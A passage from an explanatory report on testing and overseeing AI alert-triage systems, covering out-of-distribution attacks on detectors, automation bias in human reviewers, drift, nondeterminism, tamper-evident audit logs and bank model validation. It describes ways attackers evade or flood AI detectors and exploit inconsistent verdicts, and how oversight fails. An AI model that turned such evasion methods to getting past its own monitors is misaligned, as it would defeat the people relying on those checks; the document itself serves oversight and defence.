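The safety margin reduced coverage by only two percentage points compared with simple tuning, and the system met its target almost twice as often. But agreement with people is a weaker standard than being right, and 90% is far below what alert triage needs. Even if a judge made no errors on 500 calibration cases, this method could only show that its error rate was below about 0.5%, which is about 90 times the company's closing threshold.

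### Attacks unlike the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, which stops being true when a new kind of attack appears. Statisticians call the exact condition exchangeability, which means that the next case could equally well have been any of the cases in the calibration set.

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied web security systems in which a fast model closes most requests and passes the rest to a slower model or a person. They inserted known attack strings into recorded web traffic, removed one family of attacks at a time from the training and calibration data, and tested the detectors on that family. A conformal rule was supposed to close at most 5% of attacks.

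| Detector | Known attacks closed | Unseen path traversal closed | Unseen Log4Shell closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the other attacks | 1.2% | 65% | 43% |
| Model of short character sequences, trained on the other attacks | 4.7% | 90% | 80% |
| Clef, used without further training | 3.5% | 9% | 3% |
| Jev, used without further training | 1.3% | 2% | 2% |

Path traversal tricks a web server into opening files outside its public folder, and Log4Shell exploits a flaw in a widely used logging program. Both trained detectors met the 5% guarantee on the types of attack they were trained on, but missed it by a wide margin on these two. For a service with ten million requests a day, including 10,000 path traversal attacks, Kisielewicz and colleagues calculate that ModernBERT would close 6,509 of the attacks and Jev would close 248.

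Jev and Clef are commercial models that return a probability for a yes-or-no question. Their developers haven't disclosed the training data, which may include these public attacks, so the results may not extend to new kinds of attack. Both models did worse on recent exploits that bypass a login. Jev's rules closed 23% of these and Clef's closed 47%, probably because such requests look like ordinary use.

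The detectors' probabilities were just as misleading as their thresholds. Depending on the training run, ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of the unseen path traversal attacks a probability below 5%. Those probabilities assume that attacks and harmless requests are equally common. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, 5% becomes about 1 in 19,000, which is close to the invented company's threshold for closing a case. A company that applied the cost rule to these scores would have closed a large share of the attacks.

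Kisielewicz and colleagues recommend setting a budget instead, such as passing on the most suspicious 5% of harmless traffic. This does not guarantee a limit on misses, but a company can check whether the workload stays within the budget. Some researchers try to drop the assumption about future cases. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies systems that use partial feedback to learn when to abstain as cases arrive. In triage, there is no feedback on a closed alert unless a person reopens it, so such a method would depend on random checks of closed alerts.

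### Shadow running and staged release

An organisation can look for these problems before it relies on a system. In shadow running, the system receives live cases and records verdicts that have no effect, while human staff decide every case. The organisation then investigates the cases on which the system and staff disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed.

Shadow running uses the company's own alerts at their real base rate, which a staged test can't provide. But people have to investigate those alerts. To show that the miss rate is below about 5%, the company needs to see the system escalate 60 out of 60 attacks. At the company's base rate, 60 attacks arrive among 60,000 alerts, which would take 10,000 hours to investigate.

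Few teams could do that. According to a survey by the training organisation SANS, cited in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), two-thirds of security operations centres can't keep up with their alerts. Many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, so a shadow run has no human verdict on those alerts to compare with the system's. Planting attacks in the live queue shortens the trial, but has the limits described earlier.

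Shadow running also can't show how staff will behave once they see the system's output. A staged release tests this by giving the system more authority in steps. The company might first let it close alerts about test machines, then alerts about staff laptops, and finally alerts about servers with customer data. The company should decide beforehand which results would justify each step and which would reverse it.

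*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the cautious introduction of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, and analysts made the decisions. Two researchers who worked in the centre used it first and revised it until they were comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. After a briefing on its limits, experienced analysts then used it voluntarily for four months. Experts are more likely to notice errors, but starting with them does not show how less experienced analysts would use the assistant.

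### What human review can and cannot fix

The invented company's system escalates 10,000 alerts a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 1,670 hours, or 11 full-time analysts. Only 90 of the alerts are attacks, so an analyst works for about 18 hours between one real attack and the next.

Analysts who review escalated alerts can remove false alarms, but they can't recover the ten attacks in 100 that the system closed. They can also miss attacks themselves. If they wrongly dismiss 12% of the 90 escalated attacks, they lose about 11 more, which raises the company's total from ten missed attacks to about 21.

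*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites interview studies that link large volumes of poor-quality alerts to fatigue and worse decisions among analysts. How well people review cases can matter as much as how well the AI performs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance payments, in which AI flags possible errors and staff correct them. Using flagged cases and ordinary review together, 25 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target when the AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, and 24 reached it when staff corrected 60% of the real flagged errors instead of 80%.

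### Analysts who see the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without adequate checking. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, in which Microsoft tested its own AI agent. The agent sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing, meaning messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

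Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the suspicious emails first. Another group got the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent. A control group had no help. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue, a malicious email with a fake verdict of harmless and a harmless email with a fake verdict of malicious.

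| Analyst's error | Saw the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent had caught | 12% | 18% |
| Missed a malicious email that the agent had called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent had called harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent had called malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly call an email harmless missed the attack almost three times as often as those who saw no verdict. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The agent therefore influenced analysts more when it missed an attack, which is the more harmful mistake.

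The analysts had some reason to agree with the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Seeing the verdict also cut false alarms on harmless emails by more than half. Each analyst saw only one wrong "harmless" verdict, so the 46% is based on 56 judgements.

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails that the agent calls harmless, since they mostly agree with it. The product already closes those emails by itself. This policy produced most of the gain in speed, with analysts finding up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But in the same data, control analysts caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed, so a company could instead show reviewers a sample of the closed emails without the agent's verdict.

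Bono also reports that the policy doesn't reduce protection, even when the agent misses 20% of attacks. The evidence is weak. In that scenario, analysts and the agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a trial of this size could fail to detect a real loss.

These figures also change the cost threshold, which was for a reviewer who recognises every attack. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of attacks, a review prevents an average loss of *r* × *p* × €500,000, so closing is cheaper when *p* is below 25 / (*r* × 500,000). With *r* at 83%, the threshold is about 1 in 16,600. With *r* at 54%, the rate for analysts who saw a wrong verdict, it rises to 1 in 10,800, so fewer cases are worth reviewing.

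### Evidence from other experiments

Other experiments disagree about how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work, and many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully. But Bono's analysts were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise alone isn't reliable protection. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

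Auditors may be affected too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people testing generative AI worked with several AI agents. The agents helped them find more faults, but the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Those assessments may have been right, but the auditors' approval added little evidence that they were.

Selective automation also assumes that a person decides a referred case as well as they would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients with breathing difficulties. Each patient could have up to three conditions, and the AI gave a prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you"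 instead.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to normal, but clinicians still omitted needed treatments as often as when they saw those predictions. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The increase in omissions was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, though this comparison was exploratory.

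The result may not carry over to security, where an escalated alert could just as easily make an analyst more suspicious. But a company can't assume that telling reviewers the system is unsure has no effect on their judgment. It should measure how often reviewers are right on referred cases, instead of using their accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Many laws address the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that they wrongly assume people can provide this oversight, since the evidence suggests that people can't do it reliably.

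Green's larger objection is that the rules can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong. He would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to examine its case.

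The usual reply is that most of this evidence comes from badly designed review. One better design is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) calls such measures cognitive forcing, which is deliberate friction meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports hiding the model's verdict from people. On 122 questions where a model was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers helped when the model was right but not when it was wrong. This pattern didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's judgement and reasoning did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, but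 showing them two opposing judgements seemed to reduce the problem.

Bono's control analysts flagged 35% of harmless emails, so a company that always hid the machine's verdict from reviewers would have many more false alarms to investigate. A compromise is to show reviewers the verdict after they have committed to their own, and ask for a written reason if they then change theirs.

Planting known errors shows whether reviewers are paying attention. If the company adds 60 alerts with deliberately wrong verdicts to the review queue over several months and reviewers correct 45, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. Changing a verdict should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so required extra work.

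Limiting the number of escalations gives reviewers time to investigate, but if the company does this by escalating fewer alerts, the system closes more alerts about real attacks without human review. Reducing false alarms is safer. At AIDA's false alarm rate from the previous section, the company would have about 1,300 escalations a month, which would take around 215 hours to review instead of 1,670. However, Kisielewicz and colleagues found that adding about 3,000 meaningless characters to harmless web requests made Clef escalate 97% of them, so an intruder could overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms.

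These measures address Green's first objection better than his second. They can show what share of errors a particular team catches, which is the kind of evidence he asks for. But no review procedure can determine whether an organisation should use the system at all, and a company that introduces review without measuring it is doing what he warns against.

### What the law asks of a human reviewer

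Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 will require organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

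Many of the systems discussed here may fall outside these rules. The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and its recitals say that components used solely for cybersecurity aren't safety components.

Where Article 14 does apply, it doesn't specify how to prove that oversight is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes options ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has been trained and can override the system. Bono's analysts could override every verdict and would probably have passed, but only an experiment would have revealed that they missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless.

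Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

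The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores (C-634/21), described earlier, makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee approve each decision. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision, because otherwise people would lose the protection of Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities also say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

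The ruling doesn't specify how much independent judgement is enough, so a bank that relies on human review needs records of what its reviewers do. If they approve all 1,000 account blocks that a system proposes, the system may have been right every time, or the reviewers may have approved the blocks without checking them. Adding 20 unjustified blocks on fictitious accounts to the proposals would help the bank find out which.

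## How does a tested system stay reliable, and can a past decision be reconstructed?

An error rate for an AI system, a checker or a human reviewer applies to the cases, rules and software used in the test. Drift is a change in any of these that makes the earlier result unrepresentative. A company knows about some changes in advance, such as an edit to its own prompt (the written instructions the model receives with each case), and can retest before they take effect. Others happen without notice, so the company has to look for signs of them.

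| Change | Signal | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of case | Alert types that the test set lacks, or misses found in random checks of closed alerts | Plant attacks of the new kind and label a fresh sample |
| Changed rule | A dated notice from the regulator or policy owner | Correct the affected reference answers, then rerun those cases |
| New model version from the supplier | A new version number, or different outputs on fixed test inputs | Rerun all past test cases, repeat the planted attacks and remeasure any checker |
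| Edited prompt | An entry in the company's change log | Rerun all past test cases before release |
| Broken data feed | Fewer records than the source produced, or more empty searches | Repair the feed, then process the cases it affected |

A rule change also makes some old reference answers wrong. Suppose the company shortens the deadline for approving emergency logins from 24 hours to 12. A login that a manager approved after 18 hours used to be compliant and is now a violation, so a system that still matches every old answer is applying the old rule.

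### Rerunning past cases

A regression suite is a fixed set of past cases with settled reference answers. Engineers rerun it after every change. If the old model gets 180 of 200 cases right and the new one gets 182, the new model may have fixed 12 old errors and made 10 new ones. If some of the new errors are missed attacks on servers with customer data, the company should not release it. Engineers therefore need to compare the results case by case and decide beforehand which cases the system must never get wrong.

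The company should add every confirmed miss to the suite. As with planted attacks, it should hide some of the cases from the engineers who tune the system.

### Control charts

A regression suite helps when someone knows something has changed. To catch unannounced changes, a company can use a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. Staff plot a figure at regular intervals and investigate when it falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations above or below its normal average.

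Suppose the invented company from earlier sections plants 60 attacks a month and its triage system normally escalates 54 of them. If the attacks are independent trials, the standard deviation is √(60 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.3, so the lower limit is 54 − 3 × 2.3, or about 47. A month with 47 or fewer escalations would occur by chance about once in 15 years. If an update reduced the catch rate to 70%, the chart would have a 94% chance of revealing the drop in the first month. If the rate fell only to 80%, that chance would be about 42% each month.

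Charting the number of escalations takes less work because it needs no planted attacks, but a serious failure may not show up in the chart. The company's system escalates about 333 alerts a day, of which only three are attacks. If it stopped catching attacks, the daily total would fall by three, far less than it normally varies.

### Updates that the supplier does not announce

A company that rents a model over the internet may not learn that the supplier has changed it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

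The researchers detect such changes by repeatedly sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages from two batches of responses. They then shuffle the responses between the batches many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than almost all the recalculated ones, the model or its surroundings have probably changed.

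In tests on altered versions of five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year.

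An alarm is a reason to run the regression suite. It does not show that the system's decisions have got worse, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Many suppliers also don't return the necessary probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 suppliers, only 23% of reachable endpoints returned them. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI provides another clue, a "fingerprint" field that helps customers track changes to its systems.

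### Cases that never reach the system

A system that judges every case correctly gives no protection against cases it never receives. Completeness means that every case that should go through a check does. In November 2025, Ireland's central bank fined the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase Europe €21.5 million after a completeness failure in its monitoring. The monitoring used fixed rules, not a language model, but a triage system that got its alerts from those rules would miss the same cases.

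According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), the software had 21 rules, five of which compared the addresses in each transaction with lists of high-risk addresses. Configuration faults made these five rules miss some matches, so the software did not fully screen 30,442,437 transactions between April 2021 and April 2022. These transactions were worth about €176 billion and made up about 31% of the firm's transactions in that period. The other 16 rules worked, so the transactions were partly screened.

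Coinbase attributed the problem to three coding errors, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Central Bank fines Coinbase Europe €21.5m for anti-money laundering breaches*. For example, the rules overlooked addresses separated by special characters. When Coinbase ran the transactions through the repaired rules, 184,790 needed further review. The review did not begin until May 2023 and ended in March 2025. It led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, worth more than €13 million in total, although the Central Bank of Ireland could not say whether any of them involved a crime.

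That is about one report per 11,000 affected transactions. Reviewers who picked transactions at random would have needed to check more than 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that warranted a report. A control chart might also have missed the faults. They dated from October 2020, before Coinbase Europe's legal duty to monitor transactions began, so there may have been no sudden fall in alerts.

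Two simpler checks test for completeness. Staff can compare the number of transactions in the payment system with the number that each rule processed, and investigate any difference. They can also send test transactions through every rule, using every address format found in real data. Both checks are necessary because the counts will still match if a rule processes a transaction but fails to recognise the address in it. Coinbase told RTÉ that it now does more testing before it changes the code.

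The people responsible also need to hear about faults. Coinbase Europe had outsourced the monitoring to a US sister company, which found one fault in August 2021 and two more in April 2022. The sister company first sent Coinbase Europe a detailed description in February 2023, and Coinbase Europe informed the regulator in November 2023.

A gap like this makes a security operations centre's measured miss rate too low. The invented company's triage system closes 10 of the 100 attacks that raise an alert. If another 20 attacks raise no alert because some servers have stopped sending logs, the company misses 30 of 120, or 25%. Its reviewers will still estimate 10%, however carefully they sample closed alerts.

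### Why the same case can get different verdicts

Even without drift, a language model may dismiss an alert on one run and escalate it on the next. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but the output can still vary.

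Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Suppliers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A verdict can therefore depend on how busy the supplier's servers are.

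Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but if a triage agent changes one word of a search, it may find different evidence and reach a different verdict.

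Servers also save time by reusing calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which an agent used software tools. Repeated runs without reuse matched exactly, but a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B produced different output with reuse than without it in 82.5% of tasks. In a separate test on school mathematics, some right answers became wrong and some wrong ones became right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

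Each cause has its own fix:

| Cause | Fix | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Set the temperature to zero, or fix the "seed" that determines the random choices | Does not prevent rounding differences |
| Batching | Use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size | Slower |
| Reused calculations | Switch reuse off, or restore the same saved state before each run | Slower and more expensive |
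| Silent updates | Request a fixed version, or run a saved copy of an open-weight model | The supplier may withdraw the version, and running a copy requires suitable hardware |

With Thinking Machines Lab's fix for batching, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown. When only one customer needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output rate fell by 56%.

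Choosing a different model can also make output more consistent. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran financial tasks 16 times per condition at temperature zero, putting retrieved documents in a fixed order so that the model received the same input on each run. Two small models, one of them made by the researchers' employer, IBM, gave identical text every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so 12.5% of the time. But two differently worded explanations can support the same verdict, so the larger model's verdicts may have varied less than its text.

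Repeatable output can also hide uncertainty. If a model assigns almost equal probability to "dismiss" and "escalate", a fixed seed produces the same verdict on every run, even though a trivial change to the alert might reverse it.

### Measuring verdict stability

To measure stability, a company can run its system 10 times on each of 200 cases, without fixing the random seed, and spread the runs over several days so that server load varies. It then records the share of cases that get the same verdict on every run and how often two runs on the same case give different verdicts. At AIDA's cost of about 11 cents per alert, the 2,000 runs would cost about $220.

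*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used a similar procedure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the better of two chatbot answers. At temperature zero, the model gave the same verdict in all 10 runs for 40 of the 50 cases. In the other 10 cases, a pair of runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run, so a consistent overall result does not mean that each verdict is repeatable.

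How often results change between identical runs varies considerably by task. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when the researchers reran a comparison without altering anything, but they had chosen two closely matched models. In one test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), only 2.9% of verdicts changed at least once in five runs, all in cases where the model gave a probability close to 50%. None of these tests involved security alerts, so a company needs to measure its own system.

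Taking a majority vote over several runs makes verdicts more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Raising that agreement to 90% took about three runs, and 95% took 11. The least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. A majority can still be wrong, as the ALERT-BENCH results showed, so it may be better to send unstable cases to a person.

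Attackers can also exploit inconsistent verdicts. If a bank's system clears a certain type of suspicious payment in two runs out of ten, a money launderer who sends one such payment from each of five accounts has a 67% chance that at least one will go through, assuming the verdicts are independent.

### What a record must contain

Because a later run may give a different verdict, an investigator can't find out what happened by asking the system again. Suppose a server leaks data in June and the company discovers that its triage system closed an alert about that server in March. To reconstruct the decision, the investigator needs records of:

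- **Input:** the alert exactly as the system received it.
- **Retrieved evidence:** every search and its result, including searches that failed or found nothing.
- **Model and prompt:** the exact version of each, with settings such as temperature.
- **Rule:** the wording or code in force at the time.
- **Output:** the verdict, the stated reasons, any reasoning the supplier makes available, and the time.
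- **Approvals:** who authorised this version for this kind of alert, who reviewed the verdict, and any changes they made.

The company should save the evidence itself rather than a link to it, because the linked content may change. An internet address that looked harmless in March may be on a list of known attackers by June, which would make a reasonable decision look careless. Khatchadourian and Franco record the version of the document collection and the passages the model received, so an auditor can repeat a decision after the documents have changed.

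Version names need similar care. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered. A company that did this for a year might be unable to tell which version had closed an alert months earlier.

### Audit trails

An audit trail is a dated record that lets someone reconstruct a decision and its approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model and prompt were live and who approved them, but this information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

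The design has three layers. The capture layer collects technical events, such as the deployment of a new model, and human decisions. These decisions include approvals, waivers that permit an exception for a limited time or purpose, and formal statements, such as a statement that testing is complete. The storage layer adds each event to a log that nobody is supposed to edit, much like the ledger in AIDA but covering the system's whole life. The use layer lets an auditor check the log and build a timeline.

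Every event has the same basic fields, including a time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can therefore search for any deployment that lacks an earlier approval. Organisations that can't share confidential logs can exchange signed references to particular entries, so a bank, for example, can link its records to its model supplier's.

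Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that the design works with common tools. For live requests, it stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text and, optionally, a brief preview. This protects privacy, but nobody can recover an alert from its hash. To reconstruct individual decisions, a company must also keep the full text in a separate store with restricted access.

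The researchers acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If a prompt changed on Monday and misses rose on Tuesday, an investigator still has to run the old and new prompts on the same cases to find out whether the edit caused the increase. Large systems also generate millions of records, and detailed logs can be used to monitor staff.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

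An administrator who wanted to hide a mistake might edit the log. Ojewale and colleagues make such edits detectable with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same one is practically impossible. The chain works as follows:

1. The software combines the first record with a fixed starting word and calculates a hash.
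2. It combines the second record with the first record's hash and calculates a new hash.
3. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on all earlier records.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash and compares it with the stored one.

If someone changes "dismissed" to "escalated" in record 500, the record's recalculated hash no longer matches the stored one. They could replace the stored hash, but record 501's hash depends on it, so they would also have to recalculate every later hash.

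Someone who controls the whole log can do that, or delete the latest records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the newest hash to an outside timestamping service. If it does so every night, nobody can later alter the previous day's records without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. A chain still can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, or a record that was false from the start.

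### Proving which model ran

A log entry that names a model is only a claim by whoever runs the software. A supplier could charge for an approved model but use a cheaper one. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence that a particular model produced a particular output.

Hardware attestation uses a processor that holds a secret key from its manufacturer. The processor hashes the software and model in a protected part of its memory, then signs the hash with the key. An auditor compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved version. If the protected software also signs each input and output, the auditor can link a verdict to that model. The model runs at close to its normal speed, but the company needs suitable processors and has to trust the manufacturer's security.

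A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets an auditor check a decision without trusting the processor. The supplier first publishes a fingerprint of the model. For a given alert, it then proves that the model with this fingerprint produces the recorded verdict, without revealing the model's weights. The auditor can check the proof quickly, but creating it takes far more computation than running the model, because the proof has to cover billions of arithmetic steps. For large models, proving every decision has taken too much computation to be practical, but a supplier could create proofs only for a few past decisions that an auditor picks at random.

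Neither method shows that a verdict was right. If the approved model misses an attack, the evidence will still show that the approved model produced the verdict "dismiss". If Coinbase had used attestation for its monitoring software, the processor would have confirmed that the installed version was running, even though five of its rules were faulty.

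## Who may vouch for the system, and what do the rules require?

Hardware attestation can prove which model ran, but somebody still has to judge whether the model was good enough and tell the people who depend on it. That person needs access to the system, the skill to test it and the freedom to report bad results, and few people have all three.

### Five possible assurers

| Assurer | Can usually see | Often lacks | Paid by |
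|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its instructions and internal test results | The customer's cases and how they turned out | Customers who buy the product |
| Deploying firm's validators | The firm's own cases, logs and outcomes | The supplier's model and training data | The firm |
| Internal audit | The firm's records and staff, including the validators' work | The skill to test a model | The firm |
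| Outside auditor | Whatever the firm agrees to show | Detailed knowledge of the firm's operations | Usually the firm under examination |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand | Time and technical specialists | Taxes, or fees from the industry |

A developer knows the most about how its triage product works, but loses sales if it publishes a high miss rate. The customer's validators (staff who test models that other staff built or bought) can plant attacks and reopen closed alerts, but they may be testing a rented model whose weights and training data they can't examine. They also work for a company that may already have announced how much money the product will save.

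An outside auditor is more independent, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting serious faults. Financial auditors have always had this conflict of interest, and professional rules and the risk of lawsuits only partly control it. A regulator doesn't need the company's goodwill and can compare many companies, but can examine each one only occasionally.

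Several assurers may also rely on the same evidence. Suppose a bank's validators copy the vendor's accuracy figure into their report, internal audit confirms the report exists, and an outside auditor reviews internal audit's file. Three groups have approved the system, but only the vendor has tested it. A reader weighing an approval should therefore ask who last ran the system on cases the vendor did not choose.

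### How US banks validate models

Bank supervisors have the most developed rules for dividing up this work, because banks have used statistical models for decades. In April 2026, three US regulators jointly replaced their 2011 guidance. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance, usually called SR 26-2 after the number of its Federal Reserve letter, also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

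SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A fraud score calculated from hundreds of customer features is a model. A rule that flags every transfer above a fixed amount generally isn't, because the definition excludes software that follows set rules not based on such theories. The faulty screening rules at Coinbase Europe probably wouldn't count as models either.

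The regulators expect banks to check a model more thoroughly when it has greater materiality, meaning that more depends on it. Materiality combines exposure (how much business the model affects) with purpose. A model that helps a bank meet a legal duty, such as detecting money laundering, generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. A model's inherent risk is separate from its materiality, and is higher when the model is more complex, makes more assumptions or uses weaker data.

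Validation has three parts. The first is conceptual soundness, where validators examine whether the model's design, including the choice of data and the underlying assumptions, makes sense for the job. This is difficult when no theory explains why a model works. The regulators accept that other evidence may then be more practical. They name interpretability measures, such as the SHAP values that OCBC uses, and benchmarking, which means comparing the model with others.

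Suppose a bank runs an opaque fraud model and a readable scorecard on the same 10,000 past payments, and they agree on 9,700. Investigators examine the other 300 and find that the opaque model was right on 220 and the scorecard on 80. With only 300 investigations, the bank has learned that the opaque model made 140 fewer mistakes. If most of the 80 payments the opaque model got wrong came from old accounts, the validators have also found a weakness in it. They still don't know how many of the 9,700 payments both models got wrong, so benchmarking can show that an opaque model is more accurate than another model, but not how accurate it is.

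The second part, outcomes analysis, is the comparison with later events described earlier. The third is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may redevelop the model or apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. For example, an overlay might send all payments to a newly risky country for review until the bank has retrained the model.

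Validation should normally come before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the regulators suggest that it tell the people affected about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use or watching it more closely.

### Effective challenge

All three parts depend on what the regulators call effective challenge, in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. The Federal Reserve says these experts need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change.

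The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a validator at the caterer's bank discovers that the system clears nearly every payment from an old account. She reports this to the head of payments, whose bonus depends on clearing payments quickly, and he does nothing about it. The validator had the expertise to find the problem and enough independence to report it, but the system goes on clearing the payments. The bank could prevent this by letting her suspend the system or take the dispute to the board.

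Internal audit evaluates whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies. It generally doesn't repeat the validators' tests. An internal auditor at the caterer's bank might never run the model, but should notice that the validator's report led to no action.

The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how a bank arranges its departments. This helps small banks that can't afford a separate validation team. It also makes independence harder for an outsider to confirm, because judging rigour requires going through the tests rather than just reading an organisation chart.

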